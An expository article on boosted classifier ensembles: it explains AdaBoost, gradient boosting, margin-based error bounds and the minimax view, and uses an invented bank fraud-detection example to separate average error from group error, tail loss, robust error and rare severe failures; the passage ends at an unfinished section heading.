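# Worst-case and average-case error in boosted classifier ensembles

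## Boosting, voting and the different meanings of worst case

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one. It is a type of ensemble method, which trains several classifiers and merges their answers. People use ensembles because the merged answer tends to be wrong less often, on average, than the members' answers.

A fraud detector that is right on 99.8% of payments may still miss most cases of one kind of fraud, or miss a theft once the thief has changed the amount a little. An ensemble that reduces average error does not necessarily reduce mistakes like these. People also use "worst case" to mean at least five different things.

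### Classifiers, trees and stumps

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as the details of a card payment, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". (A rule that returns a number does regression.) A learning algorithm produces the classifier from training examples, which are inputs together with their right labels. Measuring how good the classifier is requires other examples, because a classifier can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting*, therefore split the data into a training set and a test set that have no examples in common.

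The training distribution gives the probability that each kind of input, with its label, appears as a training example. The test distribution is the source of the inputs used to measure errors. Most of the theory assumes the two are the same. For example, Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, assumes that all examples come independently from one unknown distribution. For a bank, this assumption is convenient but inaccurate, because thieves change their habits.

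A decision tree is a classifier made of nested yes/no questions that lead to a label. Kubíková (2025), in *XGBoost and Competitors*, reduces it to a set of rules that compare a feature with a threshold, such as whether the amount is at most €500 and, if so, whether the account is more than a year old. A decision stump is a tree with a single question. Schapire's lecture slides, *Boosting*, give "is the height above five feet?" and "is the eye colour brown?" as examples. A stump alone is too weak to rely on for anything important, so stumps are useful for showing what an ensemble adds.

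### AdaBoost, step by step

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing could be used to build an arbitrarily accurate classifier. Robert Schapire found the first method that provably does this in 1989, and Yoav Freund found a more efficient one a year later. The version that became widely used is AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995 and described in full in their 1997 journal article, *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. The "Ada" stands for "adaptive", because AdaBoost adjusts to the accuracy of the weak classifiers it combines as it runs, while earlier methods had to be given that accuracy in advance.

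Freund and Schapire explain boosting with the example of a gambler who asks a horse-racing expert how to pick winners. The expert has no general theory, but when shown a particular batch of races, he can offer a rule of thumb for it, such as betting on the horse that has recently won the most races. The gambler must decide which batches to show the expert and how to combine the resulting rules.

A weak learner takes the expert's place in the algorithm. For any weighting of the training examples, it returns a classifier with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is a fixed positive number called the edge. A weak learner that always reaches 55% weighted accuracy on a two-label problem has an edge of 0.05. Reaching 55% on one weighting is a modest requirement, but reaching it on every weighting is much harder, because some weightings put nearly all the weight on the most difficult examples.

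The two labels are −1 and +1, and there are m training examples (x_i, y_i). In each round t, AdaBoost keeps a weight D_t(i) for each example i. The weights start at 1/m and sum to 1 in every round. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the weak learner on the examples with their current weights. It returns a base classifier h_t, one member of the future ensemble.
2. Compute the weighted error ε_t, the sum of the weights D_t(i) of the examples that h_t gets wrong.
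3. Give h_t the vote weight a_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t).
4. Multiply the weight of every example that h_t got wrong by e^(a_t), and the weight of every example it got right by e^(−a_t). Divide all the weights by their total, Z_t, so that they sum to 1 again.

After T rounds, the final classifier takes a weighted vote by outputting the sign of a_1h_1(x) + … + a_Th_T(x).

More accurate base classifiers get larger vote weights. A classifier with weighted error 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and gets a weight of 0. An error of 0.1 gives a weight of about 1.10, and an error of 0.01 gives about 2.30. An error above 0.5 gives a negative weight, so the classifier's vote counts toward the opposite class.

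Suppose ten training points each have weight 0.1 and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong. Then ε = 0.3 and a = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, the same figures as in the first round of Schapire's toy example. Multiplying by e^0.42 ≈ 1.53 raises the weight of each missed point to 0.153, and dividing by it lowers the weight of each correct point to 0.065. The weights now add up to 0.917, and dividing by that total gives each missed point a weight of 1/6 and each correct point a weight of 1/14.

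The three misclassified points, at 1/6 each, now have a total weight of 1/2, as do the seven correct points at 1/14 each. The two totals are equal after every round because the formula for a_t minimizes Z_t, and the minimum lies exactly where the misclassified and correct examples balance. The base classifier just added to the ensemble therefore has an error of 1/2 on the new weights, no better than random guessing, and the weak learner must produce a different classifier in the next round.

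Schapire's example runs for two more rounds, with weighted errors of 0.21 and 0.14 and vote weights of 0.65 and 0.92. With ten points, those errors fit only one pattern. The second base classifier misses three points that the first got right (3 × 1/14 ≈ 0.21), and the third misses three that both others got right. The nine mistakes fall on nine different points, and any two votes outweigh the remaining one, so the ensemble gets all ten points right.

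The ensemble gets some of these points right by a wider margin than others. A point's voting margin is the weighted share of votes for the right label minus the weighted share against it, a number between −1 and 1. The margin is about 0.58 for a point that only the first base classifier missed, but just 0.08 for a point that only the third one missed.

The reweighting is also the reason to suspect that boosting might help with worst cases. An example's weight grows exponentially as the running vote shifts against its correct label and shrinks as the vote shifts toward it, so over many rounds the examples on which the ensemble does worst come to dominate training. But these are only the training examples that are hard for the current ensemble, and AdaBoost cannot put weight on a kind of input that is missing from the data.

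### Gradient boosting, forests and deep ensembles

Most boosting in use today generalises AdaBoost. Schapire explains that AdaBoost in effect reduces the sum of exp(−y_i f(x_i)) over the training examples, one step per round, where f(x) is the running weighted sum of votes. The exponential is a loss function, a measure of how bad a given score is for an example with a given label, and other loss functions can be used instead.

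Gradient boosting also reduces a loss step by step, but it lets the user choose the loss. In each round it computes, for every training example, which direction of change in the score would reduce the loss, and how steeply. It then fits a small decision tree to those numbers and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the score. With squared loss, the numbers are the errors left by the earlier trees, so each new tree learns to predict those errors. The widely used programs for gradient boosting are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits them with ways of handling missing values and categories and of scaling to large tables.

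Other ensembles, such as bagging, do not train their members in sequence. In bagging, each member trains on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and the members' predictions are combined by a plain vote or average. Ghojogh and Crowley explain the benefit as a reduction in variance, meaning that the combined prediction depends less on which examples happened to be in the training set. A random forest is bagging with decision trees, where each split can use only a small random subset of the features. *Gradient Boosting Methods*, a set of Boston University course notes, contrasts random forests, which grow their trees independently and in parallel, with gradient boosting, in which each new tree learns from the mistakes of the trees before it.

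A deep ensemble applies the parallel method to neural networks. The networks usually share the same design and training data but start from different random points, and the ensemble averages the probabilities they assign to each label. Each network is trained without regard to the others' errors.

Ensemble methods differ in how they get their members to make different mistakes. Bagging, forests and deep ensembles rely on chance, while boosting tries to produce the differences deliberately.

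### Where boosted trees are in use

Boosted trees are mainly used on tables with one row per case and one column per feature. In 2025, for example, the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises, and the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) lists gradient boosting among the well-established techniques banks use for fraud detection. The models run in real time and raise alerts, which human investigators follow up. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report from the same workshops that models based on decision trees are among the main types for both fraud detection and credit scoring. They warn against generalising from so small a sample, and the information came from the banks themselves.

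Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) write in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* that boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tables for two decades, but that the best foundation models now rank well ahead of them on two broad benchmarks. A foundation model for tables is a neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

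Qu and colleagues work mostly at NVIDIA and are presenting their own model, so their results call for some caution. Jiang and colleagues compared boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and one earlier foundation model, TabPFN, on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. But they ran every model at default settings and could use TabPFN on only 1,815 of the datasets because of its size limits. The two findings don't really contradict each other. The newer models also still use voting. The largest model that Qu and colleagues describe averages 16 predictions, each from a differently prepared copy of the same table.

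### Five targets for one fraud detector

The term "worst case" has appeared in the boosting literature from the start, in a sense that has little to do with hard inputs. Freund and Schapire derived AdaBoost from a "worst-case on-line framework", in which someone repeatedly divides a stake among several strategies and an environment sets the losses. The environment may be adversarial and may even set the losses in response to the division. The worst case is the worst possible sequence of losses, and the aim is to lose not much more than the best single strategy, which can still be a lot if all the strategies do badly.

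The five targets below concern a finished classifier, and an invented example shows how they differ. A bank tests a boosted fraud detector on a month of one million payments. Of these, 998,400 are legitimate, 1,500 come from stolen cards, and 100 come from account takeovers, where a thief has gained control of a customer's account. The detector raises 1,620 false alarms and misses 300 of the stolen-card payments and 80 of the takeover payments.

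**Average error (R)** is the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn from the stated distribution. The detector makes 2,000 mistakes in a million, so the estimate of R is 0.2%. Each kind of payment counts in proportion to how common it is, because nobody selects inputs for difficulty. The classical bounds on boosting concern R.

**Group error** is the error on one named part of the inputs. For account takeovers it is 80%, and for stolen cards 20%. A label that someone chose beforehand determines which inputs count as the hard ones. In practice the labels might follow the kinds of fraud that the ECB document mentions, which include account takeover, identity fraud and loan fraud. Takeovers make up only 0.01% of payments, so missing every one of them would add at most 0.01 percentage points to R, the average error. Group error can reveal problems only in groups that someone thought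 to name.

**Tail loss (α-CVaR, or conditional value at risk)** is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples, and it can be calculated without naming groups of examples. Suppose a false alarm costs the bank €5 of an investigator's time, a missed stolen-card payment €150 and a missed takeover €2,000. The average loss is then about €0.21 per payment. With α = 0.01%, the tail consists of the 100 costliest payments, which are the 80 missed takeovers and 20 of the missed stolen-card payments, and the tail loss is €1,630.

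The same number is also the highest weighted average loss an opponent can produce by changing how much each payment counts, if the opponent can multiply a payment's share by at most 1/α (here 10,000). The opponent does best by putting all the weight on those same 100 payments. Hard inputs are therefore selected by reweighting the data, which clearly resembles AdaBoost's use of weights, and theorists have made use of the resemblance. However, the opponent can only stress payments that are already in the data and cannot alter any of them.

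**Robust error** is the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, or that an adversary can make it get wrong by changing them by at most r, the perturbation radius. Suppose a thief can raise or lower the amount of a payment by up to €50. If such changes would let 580 of the frauds that the detector caught slip through and make 8,420 legitimate payments set off an alarm, then adding the 2,000 existing errors gives a robust error of 11,000 in a million, or 1.1%. Honest customers don't want their payments to look fraudulent, so a bank may prefer to count fraud alone. The detector misses 24% of fraud when thieves don't adapt and 60% when they do. Thieves have time to adapt because the detector doesn't change between updates. According to Singh and colleagues, none of the banks in the workshops lets a model keep learning after deployment.

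Robust error depends on the distance to the boundary, which is the smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's answer. This distance is different from the voting margin, and a large margin is not by itself evidence that an input is hard to attack. Suppose an ensemble has 100 stumps that each answer "fraud" above some amount, with thresholds scattered between €499 and €500. A fraudulent payment of €501 gets a unanimous vote and a voting margin of 1, the maximum, but reducing the payment by €3 flips all 100 votes.

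**The probability of a rare severe failure** concerns events that a test set will probably not contain. Suppose one payment in a million is an attempt to empty a company's account of more than €1 million, and the detector misses one such attempt in a hundred. The chance of a severe failure is then p = 10⁻⁸ per payment, and the chance of at least one over n independent payments is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the million payments of the test month, this is about 1%, so the test will almost certainly show no severe failure. For a year at the same volume it is 11%, and for ten years 70%. Long use can therefore make a severe failure likely even if nobody searches for an input that causes one.

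It is instructive to score a competitor on the same month: a rule that approves every payment without looking at it.

| Target | What picks the hard input | Boosted detector | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | nobody | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| Group error, account takeovers | a group label | 80% | 100% |
| Tail loss, α = 0.01% | a reweighting | €1,630 | €2,000 |
| Robust error, all payments | an adversary | 1.1% | 0.16% |
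| Robust error, fraud only | an adversary | 60% | 100% |
| Severe failure within a year | long use | 11% | over 99.9% |

The useless rule, which never flags fraud, has the lower average error because fraud is so rare that the rule makes only 1,600 mistakes. It also has the lower robust error over all payments, because it gives the same answer whatever changes are made to a payment. On fraudulent payments alone, it has neither advantage. Readers can therefore check a claim that an ensemble is "robust" or "good in the worst case" only if they know what selects the hard input and which inputs count toward the error.

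## What the theory of boosting guarantees about average error

The classical boosting theorems put an upper limit on average error, the first of the five targets above. Their proofs use the weak learner's edge to bound the error on the training examples, then the voting margins on those examples, and finally the error on new data. The first two steps are arithmetic and hold whenever the weak learner keeps its edge. The last step also requires the new inputs to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

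### From an edge to zero training errors

Let n be the number of training examples (the description of AdaBoost above called it m, but most papers on these bounds write n). After T rounds, the weight of example i is its starting weight times all the factors that AdaBoost has applied to it:

D_{T+1}(i) = (1/n) · exp(−y_i f(x_i)) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

Here f(x) is again the weighted sum of votes. The weights on the training examples sum to 1, so the average of exp(−y_i f(x_i)) over those examples equals the product of the Z_t. When the vote gets an example wrong, y_i f(x_i) is zero or negative, and the exponential is at least 1. The training error, which is the share of examples the vote gets wrong, is therefore at most Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T.

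Each Z_t depends only on the weighted error ε_t. As in the toy example, reweighting gives the correctly and incorrectly classified examples equal total weight. Before dividing by Z_t, each total is (1 − ε_t)e^(−a_t) = √(ε_t(1 − ε_t)), so Z_t = 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)). This equals √(1 − 4(½ − ε_t)²), which is at most exp(−2(½ − ε_t)²). If every base classifier has an edge, ½ − ε_t, of at least γ, the training error after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T). The result goes back to Freund and Schapire, and Jordan Boyd-Graber's University of Maryland lecture slides on boosting derive it the same way.

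In the toy example with ten points, the three factors multiply to about 0.52, so the bound allows five mistakes, although the vote makes none. The bound is loose after three rounds but shrinks exponentially with more rounds. If γ = 0.1, so that each base classifier reaches 60% weighted accuracy, and n = 10,000, the bound drops below 1/10,000 after 461 rounds. The training error must then be zero, because a single mistake would make it 1/10,000. A million examples would need only 691 rounds, but halving the edge to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

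### Why more rounds can help

A classifier can memorise its training examples, so zero training errors alone are weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. The older way to rule out memorisation was to limit the classifier's flexibility, which can be measured by VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Stumps on a single feature have VC dimension 2. They can give two points any pair of labels, but no stump can label a middle amount "fraud" and both a smaller and a larger amount "legitimate".

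Boyd-Graber's slides also give a limit on the VC dimension of a T-round vote. If the base classifiers have VC dimension d, it is at most 2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂((T + 1)e). For d = 10 and T = 461 that is about 105,000, ten times the number of training examples, so a bound on average error that uses this figure is too loose to guarantee anything. The bound also gets worse with every round. Yet, as Høgsgaard and Larsen recount in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), Schapire and co-authors found in early experiments (1998) that accuracy on new data often kept improving after the training error had reached zero. They attributed this to the voting margins, which were still growing.

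A small change extends the derivation above to margins. Let A be the sum of the vote weights, so that the voting margin of example i is y_i f(x_i)/A. An example with a margin of at most θ has exp(θA − y_i f(x_i)) ≥ 1, so the share of such examples is at most e^(θA) · Z_1 · … · Z_T. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, sets θ = γ/2 and shows that each round then contributes a factor below e^(−γ²). After ln(n)/γ² rounds the share is below 1/n, so it is again zero.

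For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 this takes 922 rounds, twice as many as before. All 10,000 training examples then have a voting margin above 0.05, which means that a narrow majority of the vote weight, more than 52.5%, is on the right label.

### From training margins to new data

Schapire and co-authors proved the first bound that turns such margins into a limit on average error. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, restate it for a finite set H of possible base classifiers, with |H| members. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote over H then satisfies

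R ≤ (share of training examples with voting margin at most θ) + c · √( ln(n) · ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n )

The constant c is the same for all problems, and δ is the chance we accept of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so adding base classifiers does not loosen it as long as the margins do not shrink.

The proof approximates the full vote by averaging the answers of a small committee of N base classifiers, each drawn at random with probability equal to its share of the vote weight. On any given input, this average differs from the full vote by more than θ/2 with probability at most 2exp(−θ²N/8), so the committee nearly always agrees with a vote that has a wide margin. There are at most |H|^N committees, few enough for a standard argument to show that every committee's error on new data is within about √(N ln|H|/n) of its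 error on the training data. Choosing N near ln(n)/θ² keeps both this gap and the approximation error small.

The bound is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 possible base classifiers, θ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the square root is about 1.6 even before multiplying by c, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. With ten million examples, the square root falls to about 0.07.

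Later work sharpened the formula. Leo Breiman showed in 1999 that the square root disappears when all training margins exceed θ, so the bound falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithms. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou covered both cases with a single bound in 2013, and Larsen and Schalburg closed the remaining gap for finite H. Stumps and trees form infinite classes because their thresholds can lie anywhere, so d replaces ln|H| in their bounds. For infinite classes, Høgsgaard and Larsen came within a factor of ln²(ln(nγ²/d)) of the best possible bound for AdaBoost, and Høgsgaard removed that factor in July 2026.

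Høgsgaard's theorem assumes a weak learner with edge γ on every weighting of the training sample and at least ln(n)/γ² rounds of AdaBoost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is then at most a constant times

d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

The ratio d/γ² is roughly the largest number of points that a vote with such margins could fit whatever their labels were. The first term compares this capacity with the amount of data, and the second is usually tiny. For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the capacity is 1,000 points, and the first term is 0.23 at n = 10,000 and 0.007 at n = 1,000,000. These figures leave out a constant factor, which is at least ten in Høgsgaard's proof, so the theorem guarantees nothing for 10,000 examples. I would not read it as a forecast for any particular model, but it is useful for showing how the bound changes with the edge and the amount of data. Halving the edge,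 for example, weakens the bound about as much as discarding three quarters of the data.

The proof supposes that some vote has a margin above γ on all n training examples but an average error of at least ε. It then draws a second sample of s = εn/2 new points, all of which the vote gets wrong with probability at least ε^s. Next, it shuffles the two samples together. Since all the points come from the same distribution, every choice of s points is equally likely to be the second sample, and there are at least ((n + s)/s)^s choices. Few of these choices allow a vote to be right by at least γ on the first sample and wrong on all of the second, because votes can separate points by such a gap in every possible way only on sets of about d/γ² points. Comparing the two counts limits the chance of this event, and solving for the ε at which the chance drops to δ gives the formula. Earlier proofs used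 a second sample as large as the first. Høgsgaard credits conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 for the proof idea.

### AdaBoost is not an optimal learner

A better analysis cannot remove the logarithm in the first term. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023), in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, constructed distributions and weak learners for which AdaBoost's average error is at least a constant times d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²), with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Their result holds when γ is below a fixed constant, d is at least of order ln(1/γ), and n lies between d/γ² and exp(exp(d)), up to constants. The upper limit on n hardly matters, because even for d = 10, exp(exp(d)) has more than 9,000 digits. The limit on γ matters more, because the constants in the proof require an edge below 1/2,240, which excludes the example with γ = 0.1.

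A different algorithm can achieve lower error with the same information. In 2022 Kasper Green Larsen and Martin Ritzert found that the best achievable error is of order d/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n, with no logarithmic factor in the first term. Their algorithm runs a version of AdaBoost on about n^0.79 overlapping parts of the training data and takes a majority vote of the results. Larsen then showed that bagging is enough to reach this error, with a number of random samples that grows only with the logarithm of n.

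Høgsgaard and Larsen run AdaBoost only three times, once on each third of the training data, and let the three large-margin classifiers vote. The expected error, averaged over possible training sets, is then of order d/(nγ²), which is optimal. Unlike the bagging result, this one has no separate guarantee for unlucky training sets.

Suppose three AdaBoost runs, trained on separate data, classify an input by majority vote. Let q be the probability that a single run gets that input wrong, where the randomness comes from the training set. The vote is wrong when at least two runs are wrong, which happens with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting therefore lowers the probability of error from 0.1 to 0.028 on an input with q = 0.1, but raises it from 0.9 to 0.972 on a hard input with q = 0.9. The average error still falls because the margin bound implies that inputs with a high q must be rare.

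The rate d/γ² is itself a worst case over all classes of base classifiers with VC dimension d. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) replaces it with the γ-VC dimension, which depends on the class in use. This is the size of the largest set of points for which, under every labelling and every weighting, some base classifier has a fixed edge. For stumps on k features, with k at most about 1/γ², it grows like √k/γ up to logarithmic factors. When the edge is small, stumps on a few features therefore need much less data than the general formula suggests. Bagged AdaBoost achieves the finer rate, apart from a constant rescaling of γ.

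### What a low average error permits

These results all bound the average error R, which only loosely bounds the error rate in a smaller region of the inputs. If the region has probability p, its errors contribute p times its error rate to R. This contribution cannot exceed R, so the error rate in the region is at most R/p, or 1 if R/p exceeds 1.

The fraud detector from the invented example has R = 0.2%. For a region that contains 1% of payments, the bound on the error is 20%. Account takeovers make up 0.01% of payments, which gives R/p = 20, so the detector could miss all of them and still have the same average error. It misses 80% of them. To guarantee an error of at most 5% on takeovers, R would have to be at most 0.0005%. With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, Høgsgaard's formula gets that low only at around three billion training examples, even if its constant were 1.

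The bound is exact when the region is chosen after the classifier's mistakes are known. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) considers the worst fraction α of the examples and counts all mistakes equally. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so it is either right or wrong on each example. The worst fraction includes the misclassified examples first, so its error rate is min(1, R/α), where R is the average error. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy is wrong on all of its worst 10% of examples.

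It follows that a deterministic classifier with the lowest available average error also has the lowest error on the worst fraction. This favors boosting only if the available classifiers differ in their error on that fraction, and often they don't. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) extends the result from a dataset to a whole distribution and points out that if every available classifier has an average error above α, they all have an error of 1 on the worst fraction. With α = 0.01%, the fraud detector ties with the rule that approves everything.

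Applying the margin theorem inside a region fixed in advance, as Høgsgaard and Larsen do in their proof, improves on R/p only in the logarithm. AdaBoost has large margins on all its training examples, and those in the region are independent draws from the region's own distribution, so the theorem applies. But the region contains only about np training examples, and replacing n with np gives a limit of order d ln(npγ²/d)/(npγ²).

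For takeovers and 10,000 training examples, np is 1, and the chance that the training data contain no takeovers is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. When that happens, boosting has no takeover examples to reweight. It would take about 46,000 examples to reduce the chance to 1%, and even then the data may contain only a handful of takeovers.

### The errors in the lower-bound construction

The construction by Høgsgaard and colleagues shows how a classifier's errors can become concentrated in one region. The inputs are a finite number of equally likely points, and the correct label is always +1. The number of points is somewhat smaller than n, so the training sample covers most of them but is likely to miss about d/γ².

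AdaBoost gives every training example some positive weight in every round, so a weak learner that receives these weights can identify the points missing from the sample. The weak learner in the construction returns base classifiers that each have the required edge on the weighted sample but misclassify slightly more than half of a fixed set of missing points. AdaBoost accepts these classifiers because it measures error only on the sample, and their mistakes on the missing points add up in the vote.

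When the weights are spread out, however, the weak learner returns a base classifier h_0 that is right almost everywhere, and giving h_0 a large vote weight could cancel the mistakes. The construction therefore makes h_0 wrong on another set of about d/γ² points. If AdaBoost gives h_0 a small vote weight, the vote fails on the selected missing points; if it gives h_0 a large one, the vote fails on part of the set where h_0 is wrong. Once AdaBoost has run long enough to make no training errors, the failures in both cases must lie on points that the sample missed.

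A made-up example shows the effect. If we draw 10,000 training examples from 2,000 equally likely points, each point has about a 0.7% chance of never coming up, so about 13 are missing from the sample. A vote that is right on every point in the sample and wrong on half of the missing ones has an average error of about 0.3%. Its error on the missing points is 50%, which is no better than chance and is exactly what the region bound allows.

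In the construction for a larger n, the sample misses a similar number of points, but there are many more points in total. The average error is lower because the missed points are a smaller share of the inputs, although the vote still fails on a constant fraction of them. So the average error can fall, with a good margin on every training example, without any improvement on the inputs that the sample missed.

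This weak learner is contrived, and an ordinary tree-growing program does not search for points missing from the sample. The construction proves only that the edge condition does not rule out such failures. It applies to any booster that outputs a weighted vote, chooses the vote weights from performance on the sample, and always puts weight on every training example, which includes several relatives of AdaBoost. The construction fails if the weak learner is trained on only part of the sample, because a point absent from that part may still be in the rest of the sample. This helps explain why the optimal methods split or resample the data.

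### The assumptions behind the bounds

On some training sets, no weak learner can have an edge on every weighting. Suppose two training payments are identical in every feature, but one is labeled "fraud" and the other "legitimate". If each carries half the total weight, every classifier has a weighted error of exactly 1/2, so none has an edge. Høgsgaard's theorem therefore doesn't cover data with contradictory labels. The 1998 bound still does, because it has a separate term for training examples with small margins.

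For the two results about training examples, an edge in the rounds that AdaBoost runs is enough, and a user can check for it in the weighted errors ε_t. The theorem about new data requires an edge on every weighting of every sample that might have been drawn. Even this stronger assumption does not constrain the label of any particular unseen point. On the sets that define the γ-VC dimension of da Cunha and colleagues, every labelling is compatible with an edge, so the labels of the points in the sample leave the labels of the rest open. The average error stays low only because new inputs rarely fall among such points.

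That fact depends on the second assumption, that the test data come from the training distribution. Høgsgaard's proof uses this assumption in the shuffling step, where any of the pooled points could equally well have been a training example or a new one. The step fails if the new points come from a different distribution, or if a thief picks them after studying the classifier. The average error can also rise without an attacker adapting to the classifier. If account takeovers grow from 0.01% to 1% of payments and nothing else changes, the fraud detector's average error rises from 0.20% to 0.99%, although it treats every kind of payment exactly as before.

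## Theorems on the worst reweighting of the data

When account takeovers grow from 0.01% to 1% of payments, the bank sees the same kinds of payment in different proportions. A guarantee that held for all proportions would cover this change. Boosting has such a guarantee for the training examples, and the proof treats boosting as a two-player game. Later work limits what one of the players may do.

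### Boosting as a zero-sum game

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, set up a table with one row per base classifier and one column per example. An entry is 1 if the classifier gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise. The first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and the entry is the first player's loss and the second player's gain. Both may randomise, the first by choosing a probability for each classifier and the second by choosing a probability for each example. The second player's probabilities are a weighting of the data.

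Consider a game with three classifiers and three examples, where each classifier is wrong on a different example. If the player choosing a classifier must move first, the opponent picks the example it gets wrong, and the loss is 1. If the opponent must move first, the loss is 0. Moving second is therefore an advantage unless the players can randomise, in which case either can secure an expected loss of exactly 1/3 by giving each option probability 1/3, whatever the order.

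John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this holds for every finite zero-sum game. Write L(P, w) for the expected loss when the first player uses probabilities P and the opponent uses weights w. Then

min_P max_w L(P, w) = max_w min_P L(P, w)

The opponent chooses a weighting first on the right side. A weak learner with edge γ can find a classifier with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ for any weighting, so the right side is at most 1/2 − γ. The left side must be just as small, so some fixed P keeps the expected loss at or below 1/2 − γ on every weighting, including those that put all the weight on one example. If we use P as the vote weights, at most 1/2 − γ of the vote is wrong on any example, and every voting margin is at least 2γ. With γ = 0.1, at least 60% of the vote weight is on the right label for every example.

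Conversely, if a vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example, then under any weighting of the examples its members have an average weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, so at least one of them has an edge of at least γ. The largest achievable minimum margin is therefore exactly twice the largest edge guaranteed under every weighting.

The theorem shows only that such a vote exists. To find one, Freund and Schapire start with equal weights on the n examples and, after each round, multiply the weight of every correctly classified example by a fixed factor below 1. They then take an unweighted majority vote. After T rounds, each example is classified correctly by at least a fraction 1/2 + γ − Δ of the base classifiers, where Δ = √(2 ln(n)/T) + ln(n)/T. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, about 7,700 rounds guarantee a margin of 0.1, half the largest possible margin.

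Freund and Schapire state these results for the set of all possible inputs, so in principle the vote could be right on every input. But reweighting requires labels, and they point out that in practice the booster has labels only for a training set. The opponent can put all the weight on one payment in the sample but cannot put any on a payment outside it.

### Does a larger smallest margin help?

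AdaBoost does not always find the best vote weights for this game. In Schapire's ten-point example, its vote weights for three classifiers gave a smallest margin of 0.08. Equal weights would have given 1/3, the largest possible with those classifiers.

Leo Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, described a boosting algorithm that does converge to the optimal strategy. It became known as arc-gv, and it differs from AdaBoost only in the vote weight:

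a_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) − ½ ln((1 + ρ_t)/(1 − ρ_t))

Here ρ_t is the smallest voting margin on the training examples so far. AdaBoost uses only the first term. If ρ_t is 0.2, a base classifier with a weighted error of 0.3 gets a vote weight of 0.22 instead of 0.42, and one with an error of 0.4 gets a weight of zero, because it could not raise the smallest margin above 0.2.

If large margins explain why boosting works, arc-gv should have a lower error on new data than AdaBoost. Breiman found the opposite in almost every case, which led him to doubt the margin explanation. Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated his experiment with 500 rounds of boosting on decision trees with 16 leaves (end points) each. Each pair of figures gives arc-gv first and AdaBoost second, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

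| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.04 / 2.46 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 9.71 / 7.86 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 7.69 / 3.46 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 8.89 / 7.23 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.76 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 7.47 / 7.41 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 2.38 / 2.04 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 7.39 / 6.70 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.45 / 3.18 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 7.12 / 6.67 |

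Reyzin and Schapire use the last column to explain the result. The margin bounds depend on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins, and Breiman had controlled complexity only by fixing the number of leaves. Deeper trees apply longer sequences of tests, which can fit chance patterns in the training data. There are also far more deep trees than shallow ones. A tree with 16 leaves can have about 9.7 million shapes, only one of which has a depth of 4. Individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five datasets.

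The explanation is weakest for the digits 1 and 7. There the depths are nearly equal and the gaps for individual trees are 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv has almost twice the test error.

To remove the difference in complexity, Reyzin and Schapire also ran AdaBoost and arc-gv on stumps for 100 rounds. AdaBoost still had the lower test error on four of the five datasets. Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger on three, but its average margin was much lower on all five (e.g. 0.07 against 0.27 for breast cancer). It had lowered the margins of most examples to raise the smallest ones slightly. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues likewise found that AdaBoost usually has a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost, which maximises the smallest margin directly.

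So the best guarantee against the worst reweighting of the sample can come with a higher average error on new data. These experiments measured only average test error, so they don't show whether the guarantee helps with hard new inputs.

### Tail loss and the 0/1 identity

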